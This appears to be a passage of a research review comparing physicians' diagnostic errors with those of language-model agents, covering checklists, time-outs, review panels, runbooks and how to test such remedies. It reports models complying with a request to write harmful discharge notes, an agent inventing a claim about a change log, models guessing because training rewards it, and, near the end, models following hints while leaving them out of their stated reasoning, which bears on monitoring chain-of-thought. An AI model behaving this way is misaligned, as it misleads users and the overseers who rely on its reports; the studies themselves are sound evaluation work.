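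A retrospective study in the same review had more impressive results. Among hospitalised patients with acute abdominal pain, diagnostic accuracy was about 95% when physicians used a checklist and algorithm. Without them, it was 82% or 86%, depending on how urgent the case was. But the patients were not randomised, so they or their physicians may have differed between the groups in other ways.

Most other studies in real care report how often a pause changed what physicians did. In one, emergency physicians changed their working diagnosis 10% of the times they used a checklist. In another, an alert that asked primary care staff to pause led to new diagnostic steps 13% of the time. In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025), nurses on a 48-bed children's ward could call a time-out. They called 13 in six months. Nearly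 half led to further investigation, and two led to more intensive care. *Local Implementation of a National Diagnostic Cross Check Intervention* reports that review by another clinician changed the diagnostic plan in 18% of the hospital cases reviewed.

These figures show that physicians took the second look seriously, but not whether patients benefited. A change of plan can correct a wrong diagnosis, replace a correct one with a wrong one, or add an unnecessary test. Without a comparison group, we also can't know which changes the physicians would have made anyway.

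Garber, Lam and colleagues did measure errors in a larger hospital study, *An Ehr-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*. They introduced a five-step time-out, a questionnaire for patients and an algorithm that estimated each patient's risk of diagnostic error. Trained reviewers used Safer Dx methods to judge 339 cases from before the change and 336 from after it. They estimated that about 19% of patients had a diagnostic error and 10% had a harmful one.

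Errors did not fall significantly overall. Harmful errors fell among high-risk patients, such as those who were moved to intensive care, as the break-even rule would predict if their first diagnoses were wrong more often. But the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the comparison. Even if the improvement was real, the study could not separate the time-out's effect from that of the questionnaire or the algorithm.

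The rule favours using time-outs selectively, which requires a way to choose the patients. A physician's own doubts are an imperfect guide. In the experiment by Staal, Alsma and colleagues, residents were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones on a 100-point scale. They wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, but the difference was not significant.

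Outside signs may work better as triggers for a time-out. Ely and colleagues suggest taking one when a patient doesn't respond to the first treatment or returns to the emergency department with the same problem. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* recommends one when asthma treatment helps less than expected, because the patient may not have asthma. In the vasculitis case, the scan that showed the lesions growing would have been such a trigger. *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error* describes software that estimates risk from hospital records, using factors such as confusion, a language barrier or a transfer from another hospital, and encourages a time-out when the risk is high.

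Veeva's *Achieving diagnostic excellence through prevention and teamwork* describes plans for a much larger study of 7,200 hospital patients who died, moved to intensive care at least 48 hours after admission, or needed an emergency response team. Researchers will compare the 12 months before the intervention with the 36 months after it starts. That should be enough patients to detect a modest change in the error rate, but the researchers are not randomizing the hospitals, so other changes in care over those four years could affect the result.

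## Trying checklists, pauses and second opinions on agents

Each of medicine's remedies has a counterpart for agents. A developer can add a reminder to the agent's instructions, have it review its own answer, or have other models criticise it. They can also supply a list of likely causes, or have software block a final answer until the agent has made a particular check. Most of these take little effort to try. Tests of reminders have shown, as the medical trials did, that an instruction that prevents one error can easily cause another.

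### Telling a model to hold back

The closest thing to a process checklist is a few sentences of caution in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested such sentences in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* on five models that all now have successors: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3. They define premature closure as a model committing to an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse or send the patient for urgent care.

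Their first test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The researchers removed the correct option from half of the questions. The ordinary prompt allowed the models to abstain. The safety prompt added that they must abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

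The other two tests were open-ended. One used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The other used 191 adversarial requests, which physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. In these tests, the safety prompt told the models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to say so if they lacked the information to give safe advice. The table gives the rate of premature closure with the ordinary prompt, then with the safety prompt.

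| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |

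When an exam question had no correct option, the models picked an answer anyway about 70% of the time. The safety prompt cut this to about 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it became less accurate on questions that had a correct option. The other four models lost an average of only 1 percentage point on those questions.

For those four models, the prompt prevented about 17.6 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and lost about one right answer per 100 answerable ones. If u is the share of questions that have no right answer, the prompt reduces the total number of errors when

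0.176u > 0.010(1 − u)

which is true whenever u is above about 5%. A developer who expects even one unanswerable question in 15 would therefore do well to use it, as long as both errors are equally bad.

The prompt helped less with the open-ended questions. With the ordinary prompt, the models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of questions that lacked important information but contained no sign of danger. When the missing information concerned a possible emergency, the rate was 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models respond to signs of danger better than they notice missing information. If that is also true of agents, they may be especially likely to stop looking when a fault seems routine, such as the high memory use in the checkout outage.

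Every model still committed prematurely on most of the adversarial requests. One request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same notes. This is arguably a failure to challenge an instruction rather than premature closure, since the model had reached the right diagnosis and then ignored it.

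The open-ended results have other weaknesses. The ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which may have made the models less likely to ask questions. GPT-5.4 also graded the main results, including its own answers, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (kappa 0.685).

A more basic limitation is that these models had no tools, so they could only answer the exam questions or abstain. An agent can usually look for more information. The agent in the checkout outage should have opened the change log, and a prompt that made it abstain would have left the shop with no diagnosis. The experiment is better evidence about models' willingness to answer than about whether a reminder makes an agent investigate further.

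### When caution causes the opposite error

The same decision is harder when an agent looks for something and doesn't find it. Suppose the agent in the checkout outage searches the change log and finds no configuration change. It can rule one out only if the log covers every relevant service and the whole period before the outage. If the search returned only the 20 most recent entries, there may have been an earlier change that it missed.

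*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. One example asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it contains only the top search results, or only the papers from the main track, the answer is "unknown".

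The researchers generated 2,500 pairs of such questions. The two versions in each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in whether the text implied that the evidence was complete. A model could err by giving an unfounded "no" when the evidence was incomplete or a needless "unknown" when it was complete. The researchers tried several prompts on three fairly small models. Each cell below gives the rate of unfounded "no" answers, followed by the rate of needless "unknown" answers.

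| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule for when absence justifies "no" | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second pass to check the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
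| Form to fill in before answering | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

Making "unknown" the default is similar to Handler and colleagues' safety prompt, which halved Qwen's unfounded "no" answers but more than doubled its needless "unknown" answers. With errors weighted as before, the prompt would reduce Qwen's overall error only if the evidence were incomplete in more than about 56% of cases. For Gemma, which gave far too many "no" answers without the prompt, the threshold is about 9%. The same prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, and a developer can't tell which without measuring both kinds of error.

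Stating the rule improved accuracy for all three models, by 9 to 14 percentage points. This looks like the medical finding that supplying knowledge works better than asking for more thought, but asking for step-by-step reasoning added another 4 to 10 points. The rule worked less well on real documents. When Min and colleagues used actual conference proceedings, Qwen was given the rule and answered "unknown" to every question, including those where the correct answer was "no".

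The clearest practical lesson is that developers may gain more by making tools report whether their results are complete than by adding warnings to the prompt. When the text stated whether a list was complete, models given the rule and told to reason step by step answered both versions of a pair correctly 95% to 100% of the time. When they had to infer this from the type of source, they got both right only 6% to 15% of the time, mostly because they treated partial sources as complete. The change-log tool, for instance, could return "all services, 13:00 to 14:10, complete" or "payment service only, first 20 entries" along with its results.

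### Having the agent look again

A diagnostic time-out gives a physician a chance to think. An agent's equivalent has to add something to the model's input, usually an instruction to review the work so far, because a pause alone does nothing. If the software waits ten minutes before asking for the next step, the model receives the same text it would have received immediately.

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside help. Models have improved enormously since then, but Min and colleagues found that a second look can still either raise or lower accuracy. They asked each model to review its first answer and revise it if necessary. Qwen became far more cautious, and its overall accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 became bolder and gained 2 points,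 while Gemma, which was already too bold, became even bolder and lost 2.

These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may review their work better. Still, the differences among the weaker models are a reason not to assume that review is harmless. A model that tends to answer "no" may do the same when it checks its answer, in which case a second pass only makes it more consistent.

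Step-by-step reasoning had a similar hidden drawback. It improved all three models' overall accuracy, but when Min and colleagues compared answers item by item, Qwen had gained 9 points on complete evidence and lost 11 on evidence that was complete only for a narrower question. Li, Krishnan and Padman's car-wash scenarios showed a similar pattern.

Review is more likely to help when it brings in new evidence. In the debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied, access to supporting documents roughly halved the failure rate on two sets of questions. An agent can be told to "run the one query that would best distinguish your answer from its closest rival". This takes one more tool call, and the result gives the agent information that its earlier reasoning could not supply and that may contradict its theory. Telling the agent to "check your answer carefully" takes a similar amount of text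 and may only produce a second defence of the first answer.

### A panel with a challenger

In a hospital, a second opinion comes from another physician. Microsoft built a version of this for language models, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe as a virtual panel of doctors. The same language model plays all five parts:

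- **Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- **Challenger** looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- **Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests where they would be just as informative.
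- **Checklist** makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The last role is much narrower than its name suggests. It does quality control, and doesn't ask the panel whether it has considered alternatives or prompt it with a list of diseases. The Challenger role corresponds to a diagnostic time-out.

To test the panel, the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated investigations. The panel starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the panel asks for it. When the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so the panel can't tell from a missing result that it is on the wrong track.

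One case concerned a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder that can also affect the bones. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour the second disease, but agreed to start with a blood test for IgG4 because it was quicker and cheaper. When the result came back normal, the panel put Erdheim-Chester disease first and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.

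This is how a good investigation should proceed, but it doesn't show that Challenger changed the outcome. Erdheim-Chester disease was already second on the list, and the panel might have moved it up after a normal blood test without Challenger. Nori and colleagues also read various cases where the panel and the unassisted model disagreed, a method open to hindsight bias. They report that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis while the model alone seemed to anchor, and they credit both Hypothesis and Challenger for this difference.

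Overall, the panel using OpenAI's o3 was right in 81.9% of cases, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimated cost of tests and visits fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and weaker models generally gained more.

Microsoft published further results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments, though the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that general practitioners and other generalists,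 working alone with reference materials, scored 36% on the complex cases. It also compares several models with and without the panel.

| Model and cases | Model alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, complex cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5, complex cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, complex cases | 72% | almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

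The panel did not help GPT-5.5 with emergency cases, where the model alone was already right about 85% of the time. One possible reason, based on the break-even rule for second looks, is that there were fewer errors left to fix. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 alone did better on the complex cases than the newer GPT-5.5. This suggests that some of the panel's benefit depends on how well a model performs with the baseline prompt.

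The baseline prompt in Nori and colleagues' study was very short. It told the model to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis, and explained how to format its requests. The panel's instructions added ranked hypotheses, advice on choosing tests, attention to cost and a search for contrary evidence. A single model with all of that advice in one prompt might do as well as the panel of five named doctors.

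None of the experiments in Nori and colleagues' study removes Challenger or Checklist while keeping the rest of the panel. The versions they compare differ in whether the panel can order tests, whether it has a budget and how many panels work on the case. Сизов likewise reports only comparisons of the whole system with a model alone. Pitre and colleagues did vary the roles in their debates, and assigning a sceptic or verifier had no detectable effect. Adding a challenger to an existing agent may therefore not bring the benefits of MAI-DxO.

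Nori and colleagues' study does contain a fairly clean test of a different kind of second opinion. In one version, several panels investigated the same case independently and a further panel chose among their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.5%, while the cost of tests rose by $2,449 per case. The cost of each additional correct diagnosis was therefore about

$2,449 / 0.036 ≈ $68,000

in tests. For an agent whose queries cost next to nothing, the same gain would be cheap, because it would pay mainly for computing time. (Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the models at only about $0.15 per case.) Repeated runs of one model can share a mistake, however, so they are less independent than two physicians who trained and work in different places.

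### Runbooks and required checks

A content checklist for an agent could take the form of a runbook, a set of written instructions for responding to a known type of incident. Engineers already use runbooks, so a developer may only need to put the relevant one in the agent's context. A runbook for the checkout service might include these items:

- If memory use jumps suddenly, read the change log for every connected service over the previous two hours.
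- If requests time out while waiting for the database, compare the number of open connections with the limit.
- After a restart, check memory again ten minutes later and make a test purchase.

The first two items could have led the agent to the true cause, and the third would have shown that the restart hadn't fixed it. Unlike "consider alternatives", they specify the alternatives and how to test them. They require a few more queries per incident, and the runbook has to be kept up to date.

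The experiments by Handler, Min and Nori and their colleagues did not include a list of likely causes, so the case for runbooks rests largely on the medical trials. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, an incomplete list made students more confident but no more accurate, and the same could happen with an agent. If a runbook for slow checkouts lists six causes but not the real one, the agent may rule out five and settle on the sixth. It therefore makes sense to end the list with "none of these" and to test the agent on incidents that the runbook doesn't cover.

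An agent can also ignore a runbook. Cognitive forcing makes the step unavoidable, which is easier to arrange for an agent than for a physician because software already handles every tool call and can reject the final answer. In the checkout outage, the software could search the record for a change-log query covering the hour before the failure. If there is none, it would return the answer to the agent and name the missing check.

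This guarantees that the agent makes the query, but not that it uses the result sensibly. The agent in the longer checkout run kept explaining away contrary evidence, and it might do the same with the entry about the connection limit. A required step is meant for cases where the agent never saw the evidence, so a developer should first use replays to check whether that happened.

Requiring the agent to fill in a form might address the reasoning itself. Min and colleagues used a form on which the model had to state what the question covered, then what the evidence covered, and only then whether the evidence was complete enough for a "no". Compared with the rule alone, the form improved Qwen and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic questions but made Gemma worse. It helped all three on the conference proceedings, where accuracy, with complete and incomplete evidence weighted equally, rose from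 50% to 95% for Qwen, from 59% to 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 50% to 75% for Gemma.

Even there, the form didn't solve the hardest problem, a partial list of titles, where Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 12% of the time and Gemma 2%. The researchers also checked where incorrect forms from the synthetic questions first went wrong. Depending on the model, 45% to 72% did so in the description of what the evidence covered, the most common place. A model can fill in every field and still put something false in one of them, much as Bi and colleagues' untrained model kept overstating its evidence while keeping a ledger.

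Software should fill in any field it can. The change-log tool can report which services and times it searched, so the agent shouldn't have to describe them. Software can also check that every result the agent cites appears in the record of tool calls, which would catch the invented claim in the checkout run that the log contained nothing relevant. It still takes judgment to decide whether the agent gave a rival explanation fair consideration, and a form can prompt that judgment but can't guarantee it.

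Required checks need two safeguards. An agent might meet the requirement with a pointless query, such as one that covers only the last minute of the log, so the requirement has to specify which services and what period the query must cover. And if the log is unavailable, the agent must have another way to finish, such as reporting that the case is still open and naming the check it couldn't make. Otherwise it may repeat the failed query until it runs out of steps. Because the software applies the requirement to every run, it suits quick, safe checks such as reading a log, but not restarting a server that customers are using.

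### How to test a remedy

Several of the results above are hard to interpret because the versions compared differed in more than the remedy. A developer can avoid most of this problem by replaying every run twice, whether or not it succeeded, from the point where the agent proposes an answer. One replay adds the remedy, and the other adds filler of equal length that has nothing to do with diagnosis. Both replays should have the same tools and the same number of remaining steps, because otherwise the remedy may look better only because the agent had more time to investigate.

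For each version, the developer counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. In this invented example, the agent has proposed 1,000 answers, and 700 are right.

| Version | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the proposed answer | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 700 |
| Filler | 30 of 300 | 28 of 700 | 702 |
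| Reminder to test a rival explanation | 75 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 740 |

The reminder repaired 75 answers, but the filler repaired 30, presumably because any continuation gives the agent another chance. The reminder's wording accounts for a net gain of 38 answers in 1,000, or 3.8 percentage points. The reminder repaired 25% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, so by the break-even rule it would lower accuracy on tasks where the agent is already right more than about 83% of the time. Developers with easier tasks than these should test the reminder on them before adding it to every run.

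Sharing a starting point also makes small gains easier to detect. If the two replays of each answer vary independently, they will end differently in about 150 of the 1,000 cases, and a gap of 38 cases is then about three standard errors. With 1,000 separate runs for each version, the same gap would be slightly less than two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Some remedies can't start from a proposed answer. A runbook, for example, belongs in the agent's context from the beginning, so the developer has to compare complete runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

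n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs. For a rise from 70% to 75%, this is

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take only about 290 runs in each group. With 100 runs in each, the developer could reliably detect only a rise from 70% to about 86% or higher, a much larger improvement than most of the medical remedies achieved. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore little reason to discard a remedy.

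Repeated runs on the same task are not independent, because some tasks are easy for the agent and others nearly impossible. If there are m runs per task and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number of independent runs they are worth is

total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten runs on each of 125 tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, the 1,250 runs provide only about as much information as 340 independent runs. More tasks with fewer runs each would be better. Using the same tasks in both groups and comparing the results within each task also helps, since differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

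The tasks should include easy ones, where a remedy could turn the most right answers into wrong ones, and some where the evidence doesn't establish any cause. The developer should record each run's accuracy, number of tool calls, time taken and computation used. If the remedy is meant to reduce premature closure, reviewers should also code the traces for it without knowing the outcome or which version they are reading, because accuracy can rise while the agent continues to skip the same checks.

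## Where the comparison between physicians and language models fails

Checklists make up for physicians' limited memory, and time-outs interrupt their hurried decisions. An agent can make a hurried physician's mistakes without being hurried or forgetful, so a remedy copied from medicine may address a cause that isn't there.

### The same behaviour from different causes

The behaviour itself is easy to find in models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models and found that search satisficing and premature closure were the most frequent types of error. In one experiment in *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It interviewed each patient twice, starting once with findings from one condition and once with findings from the other.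 It identified the condition behind the opening findings about twice as often as the other one.

More questions did not help here, although a reviewer could reasonably call this anchoring followed by premature closure and expect them to. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue for up to 20 questions, it ended with an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Missing information was not the main problem either. On one of the two sets of patients, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right conditions in 8% of cases when it had to ask questions and 11% when it had the whole record. A simple statistical classifier got 79% to 99% right from the same records.

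Kesmen and colleagues suggest that models may treat diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that a second diagnosis can gain support only if the first loses it. If so, the models are weighing the evidence wrongly, and a rule against stopping early won't fix that. The prompt had already told them not to stop at one diagnosis.

Explanations of physicians' errors usually mention interruptions, fatigue, workload and limited memory, but the evidence for these is uneven. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments, with 150 participants in total, in which interruptions had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *Fatigue in radiology*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) think fatigue may cause many errors in radiology, but call for research on which measures of fatigue are associated with errors. In their review of diagnostic safety research, Khan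 and colleagues note that most studies of physicians' thinking were experiments or simulations, and call for research on how paperwork and record systems add to mental load in real clinics.

Limited memory has better experimental support, though not from physicians. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, asked 175 people to estimate quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, while remembering either two or six digits. The irrelevant number had more influence when it came before the background information, and remembering six digits strengthened this effect. It was 0.61 standard deviations in the third of participants with the lowest memory capacity and 0.24 in the third with the highest.

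A language model doesn't have to hold earlier findings in mind as a physician does, because they remain in its context, but it could favour them for a different reason. Most language models process text from left to right, so the first finding can influence how the model processes every later one, but not the other way round. Wu and colleagues argue that this design, called causal masking, makes anchoring and a preference for early information unavoidable. However, their proof shows only that order must make some difference for some inputs, not that the model favours the earlier item or that the effect is large.

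*Lost in the Middle* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It trained two small models to recall lists. The model that read only from left to right recalled the beginning of the list much better than the rest, while the model that could read in both directions did not. The two models also differed in other ways, so reading direction may not fully explain the result.

Wu and colleagues also claim that their theory of models predicts the size of the effect in people. The prediction is

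effect size = κ × (1 − e^(−βL))

where β = 0.0127 comes from tests on 12 older models, L = 4 is the capacity of human working memory, and κ is a scaling constant. The part in brackets is only about 0.05, so κ has to be between 7 and 11 to give the predicted effect of 0.35 to 0.55. They took κ from research on people, which means that human data supplied nearly all of the prediction. They report an observed effect of 0.52, but the means and standard deviations they give imply nearly 0.8. This is very weak evidence that people and models anchor for the same reason.

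The order of information affects language models, but irregularly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the same piece of evidence at different points in neutral text. In four of the models, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 consistently favoured early items, but the effect was at least five times as strong under some prompt wordings as under others.

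Physicians and language models may also differ in what protects them from anchoring. Mamede and colleagues found that medical residents resisted a misleading earlier case better when they knew more about the diseases. In models, confidence seems to matter more than accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which confident models resisted an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models were swayed even when they were accurate.

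Models can also make the opposite error. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that they tend to change their beliefs too much when new information arrives, and fail to recognise when it should make no difference. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compares models with 2,507 physicians and reports that one model avoided six of ten biases but gave inflexible answers. The models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. Wang and Redelmeier's *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024) had already found that biases in models can be larger than those in clinicians.

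Two other explanations for models have nothing to do with memory or order. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing pays whenever the chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. If right answers earn one point and wrong answers lose three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Many tests have no penalty, so an agent that blames a memory leak after two queries may be doing what its training rewarded. The other explanation is deference to the user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) warns that patients who state a preferred diagnosis, or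 tell their story to fit one, may steer the model towards it. Patients can steer physicians in the same way, so deference is something models and physicians have in common.

### Does "slow down" mean anything for a model?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles the slow thinking that a diagnostic time-out is meant to prompt. It would be a good substitute for a time-out if it led the model to change wrong answers, but not if it only justified them.

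Researchers can test when a model settles on an answer by cutting its reasoning short at various points and making it answer each time. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen3 models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries. After its last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words). When the task was to choose a tool, the three models almost never changed their choice. This is worrying because agents investigate by choosing tools, although each task here required only one choice from a fixed set. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) similarly reports that researchers could detect a model's decision to call a tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

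An early decision isn't necessarily premature, because some questions are easy. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) separated easy from hard questions for two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a classifier to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through its reasoning. They also had another language model try to tell from the text alone whether the reasoning model had reached an answer.

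On questions that mostly require recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the reader could. Much of the text therefore only looked like reasoning, because the model had in effect already decided. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier's and the reader's predictions improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the reasoning helped the model reach its answer. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS. Stopping once the classifier was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

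Models seldom correct an answer once they have written it down. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages that followed a candidate answer left it unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many of the unchanged answers were correct, so confirming them was not an error. But rechecking used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a physician should use a diagnostic time-out more on hard cases.

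Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen models for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Reasoning therefore changed many of the wrong answers, though some of the new answers may also have been wrong. A model can also make the same mistake twice because the question is hard, without the first answer influencing the second.

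More reasoning can even reinforce an error. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a model, gpt-oss-20b, that recalled or made up information to support its first belief. Its wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The model may not have committed to them sooner, because if the high-effort reasoning was 2.7 times as long, the wrong answers appeared after about the same number of words. In that case, the additional reasoning all came after the model had reached its answer.

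Tests of whether reasoning reduces specific biases have had mixed results. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* found no such protection when it compared two models with their reasoning versions on 1,273 medical cases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. In the test that varied the position of a piece of evidence, letting Qwen3 reason before answering reduced the advantage of the first position by 0.49 decibans, a change of about 12% in the odds.

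For a model, "slow down" means "write more before answering". This is worth asking for when the answer has to be worked out, but it can't supply evidence that the agent never collected, such as a change log it didn't read.

Reflection may be more useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions containing either one or six candidate answers, with the same total amount of text. The models trained on six were 4.05 percentage points more accurate. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. This happens to resemble the medical evidence, in which reflection looked more promising for teaching physicians than for correcting the diagnosis at hand.

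### What the stated reasoning leaves out

A reviewer who classifies an error as anchoring relies on what the agent wrote about its evidence. To test whether a model's written reasoning is complete, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

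In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 openly available reasoning models acknowledged six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Hints that appealed to consistency were among the least acknowledged, at 35.5%. A separate keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a reviewer who reads only an agent's final explanation will miss most of them. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are identified, since three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

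*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Some hints stated a wrong answer, while others had to be worked out, for example by arithmetic. All 11 models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain. They gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they gave that answer with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. With the harder hints, this gap nearly disappeared for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always mentioned doing so.

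This is probably because a model has to write out a calculation it can't do in one step. (The models may also have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.) A trace is therefore a better guide to long inferences than to simple influences. If the agent in the checkout outage had matched times across two logs, its trace would probably have shown the comparison. But an alert titled "Memory critical" could have pushed the agent towards diagnosing a leak without the agent mentioning the title.

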